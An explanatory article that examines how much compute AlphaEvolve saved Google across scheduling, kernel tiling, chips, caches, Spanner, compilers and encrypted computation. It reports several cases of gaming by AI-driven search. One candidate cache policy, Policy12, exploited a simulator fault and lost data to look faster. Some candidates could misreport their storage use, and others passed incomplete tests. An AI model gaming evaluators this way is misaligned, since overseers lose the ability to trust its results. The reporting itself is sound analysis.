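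Google does use machine learning inside Borg, but it takes extra work. The algorithm that Ling and colleagues deployed uses a model to predict how long each virtual machine will run. Companies usually run such models on separate servers, but those servers would have depended on Borg. Worah and Maas (2025) explain in *Solving virtual machine puzzles* that a failure of the model could then have spread to the scheduler and beyond. Google's engineers therefore built the model into Borg, where a typical prediction takes 9 microseconds. They still had to store recent results to keep up in the largest zones, and they retrain the model periodically. AlphaEvolve's rule needs only a few arithmetic operations and no training data, but it cannot use any information beyond its four inputs.

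Google regularly uses an older automatic tuning tool, Vizier, to adjust the numerical settings of Borg's packing algorithm, according to Akhauri and colleagues. Vizier can find better values for settings that engineers have defined, but it can't write a new formula. If Google had already tuned the earlier rule with Vizier, AlphaEvolve's gain came from changing the form of the rule.

### What the 0.7% measures

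The 0.7% is a share of the whole fleet's compute, not of the stranded compute. If 2% of the fleet was stranded under the old rule, the new rule would have recovered more than a third of that waste. If 10% was stranded, it would have recovered only 7% of it. Google has not published the actual level, so outsiders can't tell how well the old rule packed jobs or how much is left to recover.

Google also hasn't explained how it combined processors and memory into a single percentage. For example, if the rule recovered 1% of the fleet's processors and 0.4% of its memory, a simple average would give 0.7%. A company that was short of memory would benefit less than that average suggests.

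Recovered capacity is also not the same as extra work done. Ling and colleagues measure stranding by simulating the arrival of typical new virtual machines until no more fit, then counting the leftover capacity, which would be unusable in a full cluster. But Verma and colleagues note that Google deliberately keeps some capacity free for growth, machine failures and sudden rises in load. In a cluster with plenty of free space, better packing lets Google accept more jobs before buying more machines, but it doesn't make existing jobs run faster.

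The rule considers only processors and memory, so the figure does not mean 0.7% more accelerator time for training models. Placing accelerator jobs is a different packing problem, which *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) describes for Google's TPUs. A job may need a certain type of chip, in a certain location, connected in a particular pattern. A training job cannot start until all its chips are available, so thousands of free chips may be useless to it if they are scattered across several clusters.

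Google measures this kind of scheduling by scheduling goodput, the share of the fleet's chip time during which jobs have all the chips they need at once. It exceeds 95% for jobs of every size, so better placement could add at most about five percentage points. AlphaEvolve's rule might still help AI work indirectly, such as by making room for jobs that prepare training data on ordinary processors, but Google has not reported any such effect. It is also unclear whether the 0.7% is a share of a total that includes accelerators.

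The 0.7% figure is an average, and Google has not published how the gain varied between clusters, which could be by a lot. When Ling and colleagues tried their algorithm in five pools, the share of empty machines rose by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points. If AlphaEvolve's gains varied as much, its rule would recover much more than 0.7% in some clusters and very little in others. It is also unclear how long the gain will last. Google DeepMind described it as continuous but did not break the average down by month. The right balance between matching a job's needs and leaving room could shift as Google buys different machines and runs different jobs.

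### Other scheduling gains at Google

The closest comparison is NILAS (Non-Invasive Lifetime Aware Scheduling), the algorithm from early 2024. Unlike AlphaEvolve's rule, it takes into account how long each virtual machine will run. In Google's cloud, 88% of virtual machines last less than an hour, but they use only 2% of the resources. Long-running ones matter much more, because a single one can keep a physical machine occupied for weeks after everything else on it has finished. NILAS groups virtual machines that are likely to finish at about the same time, so that whole physical machines become empty. Google can then use these for very large jobs, update their software without interrupting customers, or switch them to a low-power mode.

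NILAS also keeps revising its predictions. In one example from Ling and colleagues, a new virtual machine has an expected life of 0.2 days. If it is still running after a day, the model predicts that it will last another four days, because most short-lived machines have stopped by then. A related algorithm, LAVA (Lifetime Aware VM Allocation), fills the gaps around long-running virtual machines with ones that should finish at least ten times sooner. Google has reported only simulated results for LAVA.

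| Change to Borg | Reported gain | Where Google measured it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's rule | 0.7% of computing resources recovered, on average | Whole fleet, in production |
| NILAS | 4 percentage points more empty machines | All machines for one type of virtual machine, in production |
| NILAS | About 3% less processor stranding and 2% less memory stranding | One pool, in production |
| LAVA | About 0.4 percentage points more empty machines than NILAS | 24 pools, in simulation |
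| Running urgent and less urgent jobs on the same machines | Separating them would take 20–30% more machines in the median cell | 15 cells, in simulation |

Ling and colleagues estimate that a lasting one-point rise in empty machines can be worth 1% of a cluster's capacity. By that measure, NILAS's 4-point rise could be worth 4% of capacity where Google used it, more than the 0.7% that AlphaEvolve's rule recovered. But the 4-point rise covers only one type of virtual machine. If that type hypothetically made up a tenth of the fleet, the gain would be 0.4% of the fleet's capacity.

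It is also unclear whether the two changes work on the same machines. NILAS is designed to empty machines, while AlphaEvolve's formula, taken alone, tends to spread jobs over roomy ones. For virtual machines, Ling and colleagues describe another packing method, Waste Minimization, which is meant to leave free spaces in the shapes that future jobs are likely to need. Google DeepMind says the new rule was deployed to the entire fleet but does not explain how it fits with Waste Minimization.

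The largest saving in the table comes from reusing reserved capacity, which was already standard practice in 2015. Urgent jobs, such as those behind web search, reserve extra capacity for busy periods and rarely use all of it. Borg assigns the unused part to jobs that can wait, and takes it back when the urgent jobs need it. AlphaEvolve's 0.7% came on top of this saving.

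## Why did a 23% faster kernel cut training time by only 1%?

Making the kernel 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, mainly because the kernel takes up a small part of a training run. The gain came from an AlphaEvolve rule that chooses the tiling for this one matrix-multiplication kernel. It did not come from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, which ignores the accelerators that do most of the computation in training.

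### What tiling changes

Each number in a matrix product combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. The chip can do them in any order, but the order affects how often it has to fetch the same number from its main memory.

Suppose the chip calculates the 16 results one at a time and keeps none of the numbers it fetches. Each result needs a row of four numbers and a column of four, so the chip fetches 128 numbers. If it works in 2×2 blocks instead, each block of results needs two rows and two columns, or 16 numbers. The four blocks need only 64 fetches, because each fetched number is used for two results.

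| Block size | Numbers fetched | Multiplications per number fetched | Numbers held in fast memory at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 128 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2×2 | 64 | 1 | 12 |
| 4×4 | 32 | 2 | 48 |

The last column counts one block from each input matrix and one block of results. A chip with room for 20 numbers could use the 2×2 blocks but not the 4×4 ones. In general, multiplying two N×N matrices in b×b blocks requires fetching 2N³/b numbers. Doubling b halves the fetching but quadruples the memory needed.

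The right block size depends on how fast a chip does arithmetic relative to how fast it reads memory. A TPU v5e can do about 197 trillion operations a second but fetch only 820 billion bytes a second from main memory, so it has to do about 240 operations per byte to stay busy, according to *All About Rooflines*, a guide to JAX, the Google software library used for Gemini. Blocks of b×b allow b/2 operations per byte if each number takes two bytes, so a v5e needs blocks of at least about 480 on a side. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts the newer TPU v6e's requirement at about 560 operations per byte, which means blocks of about 1,120. With blocks of 480, a v6e would spend more than half its time waiting for data.

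Fast memory limits how large the blocks can be. Chips usually fetch the next input blocks while they multiply the current ones, so the kernel needs room for five blocks rather than three. At 1,120 on a side, five blocks take up about 12.5 megabytes, which is three quarters of the fast memory in a core of the older TPU v3 but less than a tenth of what a v5e has. This difference can determine whether a custom kernel is worth writing. jeffcarp's *A Debugging Journey into XLA, TPUs, and JAX* describes a handwritten kernel that easily beat the compiler's code on a v3 but lost its advantage on a v5e, where the compiler could use more fast memory.

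A kernel's speed also depends on the shape of the matrices. If a kernel uses blocks of 512 rows and receives a matrix with 520, the last eight rows need their own block, and the chip may do almost twice the necessary arithmetic. Smaller blocks would waste less arithmetic but require the chip to fetch more data. For small matrices, no tiling can keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* calculates that multiplying two N×N matrices allows only N/3 operations per byte, even if the chip moves every number only once. Two 300×300 matrices therefore allow 100 operations per byte, well short of the 240 that a v5e needs.

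These calculations narrow the choice of tiling but don't determine it. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide* describes the comparison of operations and bytes as a rule of thumb that leaves out details such as the layers of memory on the chip. A good tiling for Gemini also depends on how much memory the neighboring operations need, which extra steps engineers have merged into the kernel, and how the compiler behaves.

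### Searching each time or using a rule

Engineers can find a tiling by trying many and timing them. *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, part of the manual for MaxText, a public library of language-model code, recommends this over relying on rules of thumb. When Tschand and colleagues tested 203 settings across eight expert-written TPU kernels, the best setting made one kernel 2.79 times as fast as the default did.

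But the winner for one shape may be a poor choice for another. Researchers who are developing a model change its dimensions often, and each change means another round of timing before they can continue. A rule avoids the wait by calculating the tiling from the shape. This invented example shows the kind of program involved:

```
def choose_blocks(rows, inner, columns):
    if rows < 512:
        return rows, 1024, 1024
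    return 512, 512, 1024
```

The rule takes the number of rows in the first matrix, the dimension the two matrices share, and the number of columns in the second, and returns a block size for each. Writing a good rule by hand is slow because the engineer has to understand both the kernel and the chip in detail.

*WAYPOINT* (N, Somwase and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to evolve a rule for choosing tilings on AMD's general-purpose processors. After 100 rounds, the rule chose tilings 18,851 times faster than exhaustive search. Those tilings were at most 1.94% slower than the best ones the search found, although these running times were estimates from a mathematical model of the processor.

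The 23% speedup is the gain of AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini's kernel over the one Google's experts had written. It doesn't show how close either rule came to the best tiling for each input shape, and Google published no comparison that does.

### The experiment on Gemini's kernel

The kernel was written in Pallas, an extension of JAX for programming accelerators at a low level. Google DeepMind automatically collected the matrix shapes that users passed to the kernel and split them into two halves. AlphaEvolve proposed changes to the tiling rule, and the evaluator scored each candidate rule by how long the kernel took to run on the first half of the shapes, using real TPUs. Google DeepMind used the other half to check that the winning rule also worked on shapes not used in the search.

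This check matters because a program can do well on known shapes by listing a good tiling for each, but that list would be useless for a new shape. However, both halves came from the same users at about the same time, so the test is good evidence about the shapes Gemini's developers were using then, and weaker evidence about a later model with very different dimensions.

The 23% is an average, and Google DeepMind did not publish how much it varied. Some shapes may have gained far more, and others may have become slower. The white paper also doesn't specify whether the average weights all shapes equally or gives more weight to the most heavily used ones, or which TPU generation and which half of the shapes the figure is based on. Google DeepMind published the scheduling rule but has not published the tiling rule.

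Changing only the tiling made the search much safer because every valid tiling performs the same multiplication. A poor rule can slow the kernel down or choose blocks that do not fit in memory, but it cannot make the kernel compute something else. Different blocks may change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so change how the last digits are rounded, but training normally tolerates this. Google DeepMind describes the kernel's correctness as maintained "by construction". Borg's separate check similarly protected the scheduler from bad scoring rules.

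Writing entire TPU kernels is much harder for language models. When Tschand and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on this task, only 5.8% of its attempts were correct, even though it is far newer than the models AlphaEvolve used in 2025. Giving it selected TPU documentation raised that to 37.3%. In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 kernels. With 100 independent attempts at each, it produced a correct version of only ten.

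Google's MaxKernel agent solved all 50 by running several attempts in parallel, each of which repeatedly planned, compiled, tested and timed its code. It also searches for the best block sizes for each kernel. A newly written kernel may be wrong, so MaxKernel compares its results with a reference program's, usually allowing differences of about 1%. The tests are fixed in advance so that the agent cannot pass by changing them. On eight production kernels, MaxKernel's versions ran 2.32 times as fast as the reference code, compared with 2.02 times for versions written by people. In 2025, AlphaEvolve avoided most of the difficulty of writing a correct kernel by not changing the multiplication itself.

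### From 23% to 1%

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a longer process. Let T be the original training time, p the share of it that the kernel takes, and s the kernel's new speed as a multiple of the old one. The rest of the run still takes (1 − p)T, while the kernel's part falls from pT to pT/s. The new training time is

T × (1 − p + p/s)

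and the share of time saved is

p × (1 − 1/s)

The kernel must have taken only about 5.3% of the original training time. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's own running time by 18.7% (1 − 1/1.23), and 18.7% of 5.3% is about 1%. In a 100-day run, the kernel's share would fall from 5.3 days to 4.3, and the other 94.7 days would stay the same.

"23% speedup" could also mean that the kernel took 23% less time, in which case it would originally have taken up about 4.3% of training time. On either reading, cutting the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only about 5% of training time, and AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is about a fifth of that.

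The table shows how much more the kernel's share matters than the improvement in its speed.

| Share of training time | Saving if 1.23 times as fast | Saving if twice as fast | Saving if it took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 11.2% | 30% | 60% |

Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but the kernel that Google calls vital accounts for only 5% of training time, probably because most of Gemini's multiplications run through other code. Google's compiler, XLA, generates kernels automatically, and Tschand and colleagues found that it already reached 60–95% of a TPU v6e's peak arithmetic speed on operations dominated by matrix multiplication. For a large multiplication from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, it reached about 79%, and an expert-written kernel did no better. Engineers therefore have little reason to write custom kernels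 for ordinary multiplications, and can save them for cases that the compiler handles badly.

The same measurements suggest that Google could not repeat the 23% gain across all of Gemini's multiplications. An operation that already runs at 79% of the chip's peak speed can get at most 27% faster, and to get 23% faster it would have to reach 97% of the peak.

### How reliable is the 5% estimate?

The calculation assumes that the kernel's average speedup of 23% holds in training. If the shapes that take up most of its time sped up by only 10%, the kernel would have to account for 11% of training time to save 1% overall. The published 1% may also be rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which at a 23% speedup would put the kernel's share between 2.7% and 8%.

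Another assumption is that every second saved in the kernel shortens the run by a second. Large training runs spread the work over thousands of chips, which exchange data while they calculate. If a chip finishes its multiplication early and then has to wait for the others, the run is no shorter. If half of the kernel's saving were lost to waiting, the kernel's original share of training time would have been about 10.7%.

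A kernel that is faster in a test can even slow down the program that uses it. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving one layer of an image-recognition model on a GPU. The optimized layer was substantially faster when it was tested alone and had to load its inputs from main memory. In the full model, the preceding layer had just left those inputs in fast memory, so the optimized layer's new way of reading memory no longer helped, and the whole model became slower. Zeng and colleagues therefore accept a new kernel only after timing it inside the complete model.

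The white paper reports the 23% speedup and "a corresponding 1% reduction" in training time, but it is unclear whether Google measured the 1% or calculated it from the kernel's known share of training time. If Google calculated it, the 5.3% estimate only recovers the share its engineers started with, and the uncertainty about waiting and memory applies to the 1% itself. Repeating a full Gemini run just to compare two tiling rules would be too expensive, but Google could have timed a few hundred training steps with each rule.

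No later figure has replaced the 1%. The MaxKernel results cover individual kernels, and Wang and colleagues did not estimate how much training time those kernels would save.

### Faster attention code on GPUs

AlphaEvolve's work on attention was riskier, because it changed the code that does the calculation. Attention is how a language model weighs each piece of a text against the others. A simple implementation writes a large table of scores to main memory and reads it back, which is slow. FlashAttention, the most common implementation, avoids this by working through the table in blocks, another use of tiling.

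Google's version is a Pallas kernel surrounded by ordinary JAX code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. XLA translates both into a series of intermediate representations, versions of the program with increasing detail about the hardware. Engineers normally read these only to find bugs. AlphaEvolve edited them directly, although the compiler had already optimized them heavily.

The evaluator compared each candidate's results with those of the original code on random inputs. Random tests can miss faults that appear only in unusual cases, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Zeng and colleagues describe a fault that tests can miss, in which a kernel reads slightly past the end of its data. The kernel may return the right answers when tested alone, because the neighboring memory happens to be readable, and then crash inside the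 full model.

The 32% gain applied to the attention kernel and the 15% gain to the code around it. Together they made the whole module between 15% and 32% faster, depending on how its time was divided. Google DeepMind did not report an end-to-end saving, and calculating one with Amdahl's law requires the module's share of the model's total time. If the kernel took, say, 10% of the time needed to answer a request and the surrounding code took 5%, the total saving would be about 3%.

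Even that would apply only to the configuration AlphaEvolve optimized. Language models process a user's prompt all at once but write the answer piece by piece, and Zeng and colleagues note that attention code designed for the first stage may not help in the second. The tiling rule can handle a new shape without another search, but edits to compiled code can't, unless engineers work out why they helped and build the same improvement into the compiler. Google DeepMind mentions that possibility but does not report having done it.

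### Saving engineers' time

Google also reported that AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to optimize kernels, which is separate from the 1% cut in training time. According to the white paper, the work went from "several months of dedicated engineering effort" to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's blog post, published two days earlier, gives the original duration as "weeks" rather than months.

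The two versions could describe different kernels, but neither document accounts for the difference. Both also omit the number of engineers involved, the time spent preparing the evaluator, and the TPU time used by the search. The figures are best read as the engineers' rough account of their own work. A large reduction in engineering time is still plausible, because timing different tilings is repetitive and easy to automate.

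Finding a tiling rule quickly is most useful when a new chip arrives, since the old rule may not suit it. Suppose a 100-day training run begins as soon as the chips are ready, and a better rule would cut the running time by 1%. If engineers take 90 days to write the rule, it speeds up only the last ten days and saves about a tenth of a day, whereas a rule that an automated search finds in three days saves almost a full day.

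Results on AMD's processors provide some evidence that this delay is a real problem. N and colleagues had early access to AMD's Zen 6 chips, before engineers had tuned the existing matrix libraries for them. The group's automatically tiled library only matched those libraries on the older Zen 5, but was significantly faster on Zen 6.

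## What has it contributed to chips, storage and compilers?

The scheduling and tiling rules changed software that Google was already running. AlphaEvolve has also worked on the chips that run that software, a database, and the compilers that build Google's programs. Like the earlier results, these cannot be added together because they are measured in different units, from bits in a circuit to bytes in a program file.

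### Fewer bits in a TPU circuit

Hardware engineers describe circuits in Verilog, a language for specifying how many bits each number has and what the circuit does with it. They then spend months rewriting the description by hand to make the circuit smaller, make it faster or reduce its power use. Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit and asked it to reduce area and power. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

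Google did not publish the rewrite, but an invented example shows the idea. This circuit adds four products, each of two 8-bit numbers:

```
wire [19:0] total = p0 + p1 + p2 + p3;   // original: 20 bits
wire [17:0] total = p0 + p1 + p2 + p3;   // rewrite: 18 bits
```

An 8-bit number is at most 255, so each product is at most 65,025 and the total at most 260,100. Eighteen bits can hold any number up to 262,143, so the top two bits of the original are always zero. Each bit needs its own wires and gates, and a matrix unit repeats the same circuit thousands of times.

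Google cannot fix a faulty circuit after manufacturing the chip, so engineers must check beforehand that the new version gives the same answers as the old one. Testing every input is often impossible. A circuit with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion a second. Chip designers therefore use formal equivalence checking, in which a tool feeds the same inputs to both versions, adds a signal that turns on if their outputs differ, and tries to prove mathematically that no input can turn it on. Google DeepMind required the final circuit to pass "robust verification methods" and had TPU designers validate it, but did not name the methods.

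The rewrite probably made little difference to the finished chip, because synthesis tools, which translate Verilog into logic gates, independently made the same improvement later. Google DeepMind presents the result mainly as a demonstration that AlphaEvolve can improve a design at an earlier stage.

A year later, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that one circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chips' silicon. That description doesn't seem to match the simple rewrite of 2025, so it may refer to a different circuit. Google DeepMind gave no figure for the area or power saved in either case.

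Before AlphaEvolve, Google had already used another AI system, AlphaChip, for the layouts of three TPU generations, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place a chip's blocks, whereas AlphaEvolve changes the logic inside a block.

### Cache policies in two days

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor. When it is full, a replacement policy determines what to remove. The simplest common policy, LRU (least recently used), removes the data that has gone unused the longest. Better policies predict which data the program will need again, and good predictions reduce slow reads from main memory.

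Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that AlphaEvolve found more efficient policies in two days, where earlier work took months. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) appear to give the technical details of this work in *ArchAgent*. They connected AlphaEvolve to ChampSim, a program that simulates a processor running recorded software, and scored each policy by the number of instructions completed per clock cycle.

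On recordings of Google's own workloads, the best existing policy, SHiP, was 2.9% faster than LRU. AlphaEvolve's policy was 8.2% faster than LRU, a lead of 5.3 percentage points over SHiP. Without prefetching, which loads data before the program needs it, the lead was 3.1 points.

Both SHiP and the new policy predict whether data will be useful from the instruction that requested it. The new policy learns sooner because it updates a prediction at every access, while SHiP does so only when it removes the data from the cache. The new policy also labels its predictions so that two instructions are less likely to share one by accident. This matters for data-center software, which contains so much code.

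The "months" are an estimate of how long designing such a policy by hand would have taken, since nobody timed a human team on the same task. The test was also fairly easy. Gupta and colleagues evolved the policy on 11 workloads and validated it on longer runs of the same 11. Researchers had mostly designed earlier policies for a different set of programs, SPEC. Mockingjay, the best policy on SPEC and the starting point for the search, was 9.5% slower than LRU on Google's workloads when prefetching was enabled. On SPEC, AlphaEvolve needed 18 days to beat Mockingjay by about one percentage point.

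*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a still smaller margin on prefetching, where a design found after about two months of search beat the human winner of a 2026 contest by 0.3%. When memory bandwidth was scarce, the design improved on the contest's baseline by 4.6%, compared with 2.6% for the winner. Multi-core chips remained difficult because they are so slow to simulate.

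All of these gains come from simulation, and one early candidate, Policy12, exploited a fault in the simulator, ChampSim. ChampSim does not support writes that skip the cache, but compiling it for speed removes the check that forbids them. Policy12 used such writes, and the data was lost. This reduced memory traffic and made the policy look 3–4% better than Mockingjay, but a real processor that did this would lose the user's data.

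The language models also did not always keep policies within the memory limit, so Gupta and colleagues had to check the final designs by hand. Gonzalez and colleagues automated part of this check by making each candidate calculate how much storage it used and rejecting any that exceeded the limit. Since a candidate could report the wrong size, they also used language models to review the calculations and checked the final design by hand.

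### Less rewriting in Spanner

Spanner, a database that Google runs across many data centers, stores data in a log-structured merge-tree, or LSM-tree. It collects new entries in memory, writes them to storage in sorted files, and later merges those files into larger levels. This merging, called compaction, removes outdated entries and leaves fewer places to look for each item, but it also rewrites old data.

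Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve refined Spanner's compaction heuristics and reduced write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data written to storage divided by the amount users asked to store. If users store 1 GB and the database writes 10 GB, including rewrites, the write amplification is 10. A 20% reduction would mean writing 8 GB instead.

The choice of which file to merge next can greatly affect how much data a database writes. RocksDB, a widely used open-source database, picks the file whose range of entries overlaps the fewest files in the next level, according to *Multi-Queue SSD I/O Modeling & Its Implications for Data Structure Design* (2025). If every file is 1 GB, merging a file that overlaps three others writes up to 4 GB, while merging one that overlaps eight writes up to 9 GB. Google has not published the rule that AlphaEvolve found for Spanner.

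Writing less data leaves storage devices more capacity for other work. It also makes solid-state drives last longer, because they tolerate only a limited number of writes, as *CompassDB* (2024) explains. But a 20% cut in write amplification does not mean Spanner needs 20% less storage or runs 20% faster.

The reduction in Spanner's write amplification may also have come with slower reads or more wasted space. *Constructing and Analyzing the LSM Compaction Design Space* (2022) describes compaction as a tradeoff in which more rewriting allows faster reads and wastes less space. A database can therefore reduce write amplification simply by compacting less often. Choosing better files to compact could avoid these drawbacks, but Google DeepMind gave no figures for Spanner's read speed or storage use before and after the change.

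### Smaller programs from a new compiler rule

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. In its report, Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with "insights" for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software, meaning the size of its program files, by nearly 9%. The figure probably comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which reports an average reduction of 8.79%.

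Magellan uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rules inside a compiler. Its main experiment is on inlining, where the compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Copying a long function into 20 places makes a program larger. But if only one place calls the function, inlining removes both the call and the separate function, and the program shrinks. Inlining can also reveal code that never runs, which the compiler then deletes.

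The evaluator built a new compiler with each candidate rule, used it to compile a Google search application, and measured the size of the resulting file. As in Borg, a separate check keeps a bad rule from causing errors. After a day and a half, the best rule made the application 5.23% smaller than the standard rule in LLVM, the open-source compiler system that Google uses. AlphaEvolve found good rules faster when it wrote only the logic and Vizier, Google's older tuning tool, set the numbers. This combination passed a 5% reduction in about five hours.

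The 8.79% is the average for more than ten production programs. Google's existing neural network for the same decision achieved 8.52%, so programs compiled with the new rule are only about 0.3% smaller than with the network. As with the scheduling rule, the main advantage is readable code, here 143 lines, that needs no retraining. The rule also kept working on four monthly versions of the search application. Chen and colleagues describe it as deployable but do not report that Google has deployed it.

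Program speed, which matters more for saving compute, was much harder to improve. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got stuck at a rule that made the test program 2.4% slower than LLVM's own rule did. A new search with Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat LLVM's rule after about a week. The search beat it, by 0.61%, only when Gemini 3 Pro started from the best rule found with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For another compiler task, deciding which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, the best rule remained 0.15% behind the existing one.

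### Encrypted computation on TPUs

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could have a cloud company analyze patient records without letting the company read them. But these calculations need roughly 100 to 100,000 times as much computation and memory as ordinary ones.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* started from two expert-written libraries, Jaxite and CROSS, which use different encryption schemes. AlphaEvolve changed their code, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. The searches used 100 TPU v5e chips and found these improvements within 24 hours:

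| Operation | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping, which refreshes encrypted data so that calculation can continue (Jaxite) | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5 times |
| Rotating an encrypted list of numbers (CROSS) | 4.85 ms | 3.71 ms | 1.31 times |
| Multiplying two encrypted lists (CROSS) | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms | 1.18 times |

For bootstrapping, AlphaEvolve first reorganized a loop so that the chip loaded shared values less often, which cut the time to 7.8 milliseconds. It then split a large block of data in two so that the chip could fetch one part while working on the other, which cut the time to 6.3 milliseconds. The largest single saving came from deleting a conversion between number formats, which was unnecessary because the values always lay between 0 and 255 and the existing format could represent them exactly.

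Speeding up one small operation in isolation did not make bootstrapping faster, so the team let AlphaEvolve change several parts together and scored the whole bootstrapping operation. The team also had to extend an early version of the tests, because it did not cover every entry in a small lookup table and candidates could pass with incomplete code.

Even with better tests, a human programmer reviews the winning program before merging it into the library. According to the paper, automatically proving that the old and new programs are equivalent is an unsolved research problem in this setting. The TPU circuit was easier to verify because chip designers have mature tools for comparing circuits. The bootstrapping improvements are in Jaxite's public code, so anyone with a TPU can test them. They save Google little compute unless it runs a lot of encrypted computation, and Google has not reported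 how much it runs.

### ECO fixes many small inefficiencies

While AlphaEvolve tests thousands of versions of one important component, another Google system, ECO (Engine for Code Optimization), makes small, familiar fixes in thousands of places. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) explains that much of the processing in Google's data centers goes to programs that are each too small to justify an engineer's time.

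A typical fix is to reserve memory for a growing list in advance. When a list outgrows its reserved memory, the program has to find a larger space and copy everything over. If the final length is known beforehand, one extra line can reserve enough memory at the start. Traditional tools can add that line in simple cases, but they fail to when the length depends on code elsewhere or on the meaning of a variable.

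ECO works in five steps:

1. It searches the history of Google's code for past changes that improved performance, and groups them by the mistake they fixed.
2. It uses measurements from running programs to find the functions that consume the most processing, then looks among them for code that resembles a known mistake.
3. A language model writes the fix.
4. Automated tests check the fix, the model reviews its own work against a list of common errors, and the engineers who own the code decide whether to accept it.
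5. After release, Google monitors the program and reverses the change if performance gets worse.

Over one year, Google accepted more than 6,400 of these changes, covering over 25,000 lines, and reversed fewer than 0.5% of the changes. Lin and colleagues estimate the savings at several hundred thousand normalized cores, each equal to the processing power of one core on a reference machine. Google has not published how many cores it has, but if its fleet had, say, 50 million normalized cores, the scheduling rule's 0.7% saving would equal 350,000 of them, so ECO's savings could be similar in size. However, the 0.7% covers memory as well as processors.

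Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is very old by 2026 standards, and found that it did worse than a human expert. ECO can still save a lot because it covers far more code than people have time to inspect. The researchers estimate that generating 10,000 changes would cost about $3,000 in model fees, even at the prices of a much newer model.

Human review limits how much of this output Google can use. About 57% of the fixes for growing lists reached production, but only 15% of the fixes that removed repeated table lookups did. The lookup fixes require more understanding of the surrounding code. One reviewer also replaced a correct fix with one that greatly increased processor use, and Google had to reverse the change. Because ECO has dealt with the simple inefficiencies, the remaining ones require more complex changes and produce more false alarms.

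### How long each layer takes

A successful search saves compute only after Google rolls out the result. Google has not published how long its rollouts took, so the last column of this table is a rough estimate based on the work required after the search.

| Layer | Search time | Evidence of use | Likely time from finished search to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and tiling rules | Days for tiling; not published for scheduling | In production, with measured gains | Weeks, for testing and gradual rollout |
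| Ordinary program code (ECO) | No evolutionary search | In production, with measured gains | Days to weeks, for review and the program's next release |
| Encrypted computation | Up to 24 hours | In a public library | Weeks, for review and release |
| Spanner compaction | Not published | Google reports a gain in Spanner but gives no rollout date | Weeks to months, because errors could affect stored data |
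| Compiler rules | 1.5 days for program size | Tested on production programs; no reported deployment | Weeks to months, because Google has to rebuild each program |
| TPU circuits | Not published | Built into a chip; no published saving | One year or more, for the rest of the design, manufacturing and installation |
| Cache policies | 2–18 days | Simulation only | Years, because a new processor has to include the policy |

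The clearest savings so far are in software that Google can change on its existing machines. The evidence for chips is weaker, and their benefits take longer to arrive because designing a chip often takes years, according to Google DeepMind.

Public sources allow only a rough estimate of the delay between the search that produced the 2025 circuit and its large-scale installation. When Google DeepMind announced the circuit, it did not name the upcoming TPU that would contain it. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) described Google's next family of chips in April 2026, 11 months after the announcement. If the circuit is in that family, the delay was at least 11 months, plus any time from the search to the announcement and from the description to large-scale installation.

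For chips, cutting the search from several months to two days therefore shortens the total wait only slightly. A faster search can still help designers compare more options before they settle on one. Gupta and colleagues also suggest building adjustable settings into a chip, so engineers can keep improving it after installation. They let AlphaEvolve tune 13 settings of their SPEC cache policy separately for each program. The tuning took less than eight days and added 1.5% to the policy's simulated speed. They measured that gain on the same runs they used for tuning, so it may be smaller on new work.

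## How much does one round of savings add to the next?

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule made Gemini cheaper to train, and Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so one saving could help produce another. Google DeepMind called this possibility "intriguing" in its white paper. But the company judged the gains so far "moderate" and expected the feedback to take "on the order of months" to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve.

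Google has not published data on how much the gains compound, but some arithmetic suggests that a 1% saving in training by itself adds very little to the next saving.

### The links in the loop

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Gemini, working through AlphaEvolve, proposes a better tiling rule | Demonstrated: Google timed the kernel on real TPUs |
| Training gets cheaper | Reported: 1% less training time, though Google may have calculated this rather than measured it |
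| The saving pays for a better model or more experiments | Inferred: Google has not reported how it used the saved time |
| The better model makes the next search more productive | Partly demonstrated, but only for much larger differences between models |
| The next search makes training cheaper again | Not demonstrated: Google has published no second figure for Gemini's training time |

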